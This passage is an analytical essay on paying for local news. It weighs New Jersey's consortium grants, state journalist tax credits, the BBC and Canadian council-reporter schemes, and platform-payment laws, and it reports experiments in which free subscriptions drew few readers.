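The consortium's *Impact Report 2025-2026* (Siemazsko, 2026) reports that 46 grantees had produced 17,755 original stories by May 2026. The total doesn't show how many they would have published anyway. The breakdown by county is more informative. Rural Salem County, with about 66,000 people, got 2,521 stories, or 38 for every 1,000 residents. Union County, near New York, has nearly 600,000 people and got 237. The money has reached some places that advertisers neglect, although grantees had produced nothing specifically for Monmouth or Sussex counties.

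MercerMe, a news site in Hopewell Valley, provides the best evidence that funding led to extra reporting. Its grant helped it hire a full-time editor, Seth Siditsky, who noticed that nobody was covering the school board, a year after voters had rejected extra school spending. The site now reports regularly on the board's meetings, and the grant's effect is easy to see because there was no coverage before.

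Reporting by some grantees also changed what officials did. Morristown's mayor proposed a ban on sleeping in public places, then asked the council to withdraw it soon after Morristown Green's story provoked an outcry. The Hammonton Gazette revealed that a theatre receiving local tax money had run up $1.5 million in debt, and the local government suspended the theatre's funding and began investigating. The consortium chose these examples, but anyone can check the council's decisions.

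The consortium's estimate of jobs is less convincing. It credits its grantees with about 370 new jobs and $24 million in annual payroll, or roughly $65,000 a job. But only 32 of those jobs are full-time, while 71 are part-time and 268 are freelance or contract work, so the payroll figure seems to treat occasional freelancers as full-time employees. At $65,000 each, the 32 full-time jobs would account for about $2 million.

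The record is weakest on survival. Even with the consortium's money, only about half of the grantees can cover all their expenses, including the owner's pay. The figures cover around 40 current grantees of the 82 organisations the consortium has funded, so they wouldn't include a former grantee that had closed. New Jersey lost nearly 50 outlets in five years. The grants may have prevented further losses, but they weren't large enough to reverse the trend.

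Nor have they been steady.

| Fiscal year | State money for the consortium |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $0.5 million |
| 2022 | $2 million |
| 2023 | $4 million |
| 2024 | $4 million |
| 2025 | $3 million |
| 2026 | $2.5 million, after a first proposal of zero |
| 2027 | $1 million, after a first proposal of zero |

The figures up to 2024 come from the New Jersey Civic Information Consortium's *2024 Impact Report* (2024). The 2025 figure and the first proposal for 2026 come from a later press release by the consortium. The rest comes from *New Jersey Lawmakers Restore Funding for the Civic Information Consortium* (2026) by Free Press, an American advocacy group that campaigned for the consortium (not the Dutch organisation Free Press Unlimited).

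The New Jersey Civic Information Consortium (2026) reports that it postponed its June 2026 grants until legislators had settled the budget, then gave 13 organisations renewals of only six months. It is hard to hire anyone on six months of funding. The consortium can also become the main funder of the smallest outlets. About 35% of its grantees have budgets below $100,000, and its average grant has been about $61,000, which would supply more than half of such an outlet's income. Some outlets have outgrown this dependence. Morristown Green's income from advertising and readers, for example, rose by 52% between 2023 and 2025.

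New Jersey has meanwhile taken money away from local papers. In 2025 it stopped requiring public bodies to publish legal notices in newspapers. State agencies spent less than $1 million on advertising in local and community media in 2024, while their contracts with large marketing firms were worth several million. A bill now before the legislature would direct at least 30% of the agencies' advertising budgets to local news organisations. If it passed, it might help more papers than the consortium does, without requiring grant applications.

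### Paying part of a reporter's salary

Illinois supports local news through a tax credit instead of grants. Since 2025 the state has offered news organisations $15,000 a year for each full-time journalist they employ, and $10,000 for each new journalism job. The credit is refundable, so an outlet that owes less tax than the credit gets the difference in cash, and nonprofits benefit too. The programme can spend up to $25 million over five years.

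In their first year, the Illinois credits supported more than 260 jobs at 55 news organisations, according to Rebuild Local News' *Supporting Local Reporting in Illinois*. The group helped design the law, but it based the analysis on state records and interviews, and it says the full effects can't be measured yet. In the second year, 55 organisations again received money, half of which went outside the Chicago area and 40% to nonprofits. These figures come from the Medill Local News Initiative's *A Cross Section of Illinois News Entities Get $4.3 Million from State* (2026), which relies on records Medill obtained under freedom of information law.

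Publishers claimed all the money for keeping journalists in both years but left most of the hiring money unclaimed, taking only $260,000 of the $1 million available in 2025. "We're hanging on by a thread," one neighbourhood publisher told Rebuild Local News. The hiring credit covers less than a fifth of a $53,000 salary, and only for one year.

This makes output hard to measure. The hiring credit pays only for additional journalists, so its effect would be easy to see, but few publishers want it. The popular retention credit may keep a reporter who was about to lose their job, or it may go to a publisher who had no plans to cut anyone. One larger publisher said the money had saved jobs, but only a comparison with similar newsrooms that missed out could show how often this happened. Such a comparison is possible in Illinois, which pays retention credits in order of application until the money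 runs out. Some publishers reported applying too late in 2026, and they could be compared with publishers who applied just in time.

The credits didn't prevent the worst closures. Medill Local News Initiative's *Paddock closes at least 13 Illinois newspapers, adding five new news deserts* (2026) reports that Paddock shut most of its papers with little warning in the credit programme's second year. Illinois also requires news organisations to give 120 days' notice before a sale, so that local buyers can make an offer, but the law doesn't cover closures.

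A credit may help a paper for only a short time if its revenue keeps falling. The invented weekly with a $10,400 loss after a bad year would receive $15,000 for one qualifying reporter and end the year $4,600 ahead. If revenue fell another 5% the following year and nothing else changed, it would lose about $9,700 even with a second credit.

The credit does carry a low risk of dependence. One recipient expected it to add about 15% to its income, which would make the credit about 13% of the new total. A newsroom with three months' reserves that lost 13% of its income could continue unchanged for nearly two years.

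New York passed its own tax credit before Illinois did, with different rules. The state will pay half of a journalist's wages, for a credit of up to $25,000, and has set aside up to $30 million a year. The NewsGuild-CWA's *New York starts accepting applications to support newsroom jobs with tax credits* notes that nonprofit newsrooms aren't eligible, which excludes much of what foundations have funded. The governor announced in February 2026 that applications would open, almost two years after the law passed (Orleans Hub's *Governor announces first-in-nation $30 million tax credit program to help news organizations* (2026)). That delay makes an earlier success story doubtful. Within months of the law's passage, Editor & Publisher's *Empire State Local News Coalition celebrates the launch of three newspapers* carried the campaign coalition's announcement linking three new papers near New York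 City to the credit. The owners may have been counting on the money, but they opened before the state had paid anyone.

California's governor signed a similar law on 30 September 2026, giving newsrooms tax credits of up to $20,000 a year for each journalist they keep, according to *NewsGuild-backed bill providing tax credits to California newsrooms becomes law* (2026) by The NewsGuild-CWA, a union that lobbied for the law. The credits start in 2027, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs Bill to Boost Local Newsrooms* (2026). Critics are already asking who will benefit and at what cost, Henry's *Gov. Newsom Approves Tax Credits for Newsrooms* (2026) reports.

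Rebuild Local News expects public policies of all kinds to raise about $92 million for community outlets in 2026. At $53,000 per reporter, that would pay for about 1,700 reporters nationwide. The FCC has estimated that covering every local government would take 50,000.

### Buying the council report directly

Some funding in Britain and Canada pays for specific reporting jobs. The BBC has funded the Local Democracy Reporting Service since 2018, at a cost of up to £8 million a year. Regional publishers employ the service's roughly 165 reporters, who cover councils and other public bodies. All the partner news organisations can use their stories. Canada's Local Journalism Initiative began in 2019 with C$50 million over five years and pays for journalists in places with little coverage. The federal government extended it in 2024 with another C$58.8 million over three years.

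Schemes that give publishers a free council reporter come closest to paying directly for coverage, because the money is spent as intended only if someone attends the meetings. Counting those reporters' stories would still overstate the gain, since a publisher can move its own reporter to more profitable work. Residents gain most where the publisher had stopped sending anyone to meetings.

The BBC scheme is less risky for publishers than a grant that covers the rent, because a publisher that lost it would lose one reporter and not the newspaper. But it is very risky for the coverage, since every council in the scheme could lose its reporter at once if the BBC withdrew. That question could arise soon, because the BBC's charter, which sets out its purpose and funding, expires at the end of 2027.

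### Making platforms pay

In 2021, Australia passed a law that allowed the government to force Google and Facebook into arbitration with publishers over payment for news. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week and restored it after the government amended the bill. The government never used its power against either company, because both signed private deals with publishers. A former head of the competition regulator valued those deals at more than A$200 million a year.

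The deals paid for some additional reporting. The ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, used its share to hire more than 50 journalists outside the big cities. But the terms were confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rest of the money paid for reporters. Facebook also refused to deal with several smaller publishers. In March 2024 Meta announced that it wouldn't renew its agreements, so publishers would lose income that the law was meant to secure.

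Canada passed its own version in 2023 and fared worse with Meta, which began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram there that August. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, which a nonprofit collective distributes among news organisations, mostly by how many journalists they employ. A year into the block, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian academic research group, found that news outlets had lost about 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram and that around 30% of local outlets had stopped posting on social media altogether.

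This was close to the worst outcome for correcting a county rumour. Someone could still post in a Canadian Facebook group that the clinic was closing, but a neighbour couldn't reply with a link to the local paper's story. A paper might have gained money for reporters but lost the easiest way to reach the people who had seen the rumour.

American states have been more cautious. Oregon's legislature declined in June 2025 to pass a bill that would have required technology companies to pay local outlets $122 million a year. California negotiated instead, and according to Rebuild Local News' *A Year in Review for Local News Legislation*, the state and Google are sharing the cost of a $20 million Civic Media Fund. The foundation that will run the fund belongs to Press Forward's network. In New Jersey, Google is also paying for a course that teaches the consortium's grantees to depend less on grants.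 An outlet in either state could therefore have a government, a foundation and a technology company as supporters, with two of them drawing on the same budget.

### Can a government pay for news without influencing it?

The usual objection to public money is that reporters won't scrutinise a government that pays them, or that the government will punish those who do. The risk is real at small scale. The elderly owner of The Tuskegee News in Alabama was ready to close the paper because it had no buyer, but a government agency then bought it. Macon County kept its newspaper, but readers now have to trust the agency not to interfere with the editor.

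New Jersey limits political influence by keeping politicians out of decisions on individual grants. Five public universities take part in the consortium, and an independent board controls the money, according to Free Press (2022). Canada's local journalism scheme similarly lets nonprofit organisations choose the newsrooms. Illinois removes almost all discretion by giving every outlet that meets its criteria the same amount per journalist, whatever the outlet publishes about the governor, until the money runs out. Outlets must disclose who owns them, publish regularly and stay below a limit on income from political groups. The income limit is meant to exclude partisan sites posing as local news, and Rebuild Local News found none among the first year's recipients.

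It also found no allegations that Illinois officials had favoured particular newsrooms. This is limited evidence of editorial independence, because the programme had run for only a year and an editor who quietly drops a story to protect a subsidy doesn't file a complaint. The programme's design is stronger evidence, since it gives officials no easy way to reward or punish one newsroom.

A formula can't protect newsrooms from a decision that affects all of them. New Jersey's independent board hasn't stopped governors from proposing to give it no money two years in a row, just as approving money two years ahead didn't save American public broadcasters. *Senate, No. 2139* (2026), a bill introduced in the New Jersey Senate in January 2026, would add rules for tracking grantees' progress and require each one to post a statement on its website. Both requirements sound harmless, but they show that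 legislators can attach conditions later.

Funding formulas also need a definition of journalism, and every definition excludes someone. Illinois pays only for employees, so a couple who run a weekly as sole proprietors may get nothing, and at least one publisher reorganised the business to qualify. At least one public university concluded that its radio station was ineligible. Such exclusions could matter more than political bias in southern Illinois, where few newsrooms are left.

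The danger of government funding also depends on whether reporters cover the government that pays them. Morristown Green could embarrass its mayor while taking state money because the mayor has no vote on the state budget. But the consortium also funds NJ State House News Service, which trains students to cover the legislature, and the legislature sets the consortium's funding every June. Foundation money or a dedicated tax would suit that newsroom better.

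### What happens when the news is free?

If every outside funder can stop paying, readers look like the safest source of income. Several of these programmes assume that more people would read local news if it were free, and researchers have tested that assumption directly.

In a 2021 experiment with 5,059 Pennsylvania residents, Hopkins and Gorton offered 2,529 of them, chosen at random, a free online subscription to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette or the Philadelphia Inquirer (*Unsubscribed and undemanding*, 2024). Only 44 accepted, or 1.7% (CJR, *They Gave Local News Away for Free. Virtually Nobody Wanted It*, 2024).

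Andrew Trexler, a political scientist, found a similar result in North Carolina, according to the University at Buffalo's *Making Local News Free to Read Does Not Increase Readership* (2026). During the 2022 election season, he gave about 500 registered voters in Chatham County two free months of The News & Observer, the Raleigh daily. Nineteen of them (3.8%) ever logged in, and five used the subscription ten times or more. The newspaper also emailed them dozens of newsletters, and they opened more than half. Afterwards, the voters knew no more about politics than people who received nothing, and were no more likely to vote or to trust the media.

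Both experiments were independent of any funder, and they cast serious doubt on the idea that price keeps most people away. The results are less conclusive about small towns because both teams offered large city papers, and someone in Chatham County may care little about Raleigh's council. People keen on local news may already have subscribed, and others may have mistaken the offer for junk mail. But *Does the Media Matter?*, by Gerber, Karlan and Bergan, found that even free home delivery of the Washington Post or the Washington Times to some households before Virginia's 2005 election for governor had no effect on political knowledge or turnout.

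In a 2026 survey for the New Jersey Civic Information Consortium, however, 65% of residents said they wanted more local news (*Stay Informed*). Many people evidently like the idea of a local paper more than reading one. Martin and colleagues found that readers would pay for local reporting, but only among people already on a newspaper's website. The two findings are consistent if a minority values local news a lot and most people hardly look for it. Price still matters to some of that minority, since poorer households read less when their paper began to charge.

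This suggests that funders should pay for reporters before paying to remove a paywall. The reporting still benefits everyone in the county, including the 98% who turned down the subscription, because a county borrows more cheaply when someone watches its officials. Correcting a rumour is harder because most residents won't visit a newsroom's website, even if it is free. To reach them, HudPost, a New Jersey grantee, has a Spanish-language newspaper print its stories and distribute them in the county's news boxes.

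People might also learn to read local news regularly. Dudley (2026), in *Project gets high schoolers reading newspapers*, describes an experiment in 243 French high schools during the 2024–25 school year. Researchers combined free subscriptions with media literacy lessons and got students reading newspapers. Dudley campaigns for the newspaper industry, and students who read a paper while their teacher is discussing it may stop when the course ends. The result is still more promising than those of the two American trials, which offered people online access but little reason to use it.

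An outlet may not need donations from most residents. After MercerMe hired its editor, its number of regular donors rose from 270 to 404 in about a year. If all 404 gave about $131 a year, they would cover one reporter's $53,000 salary.
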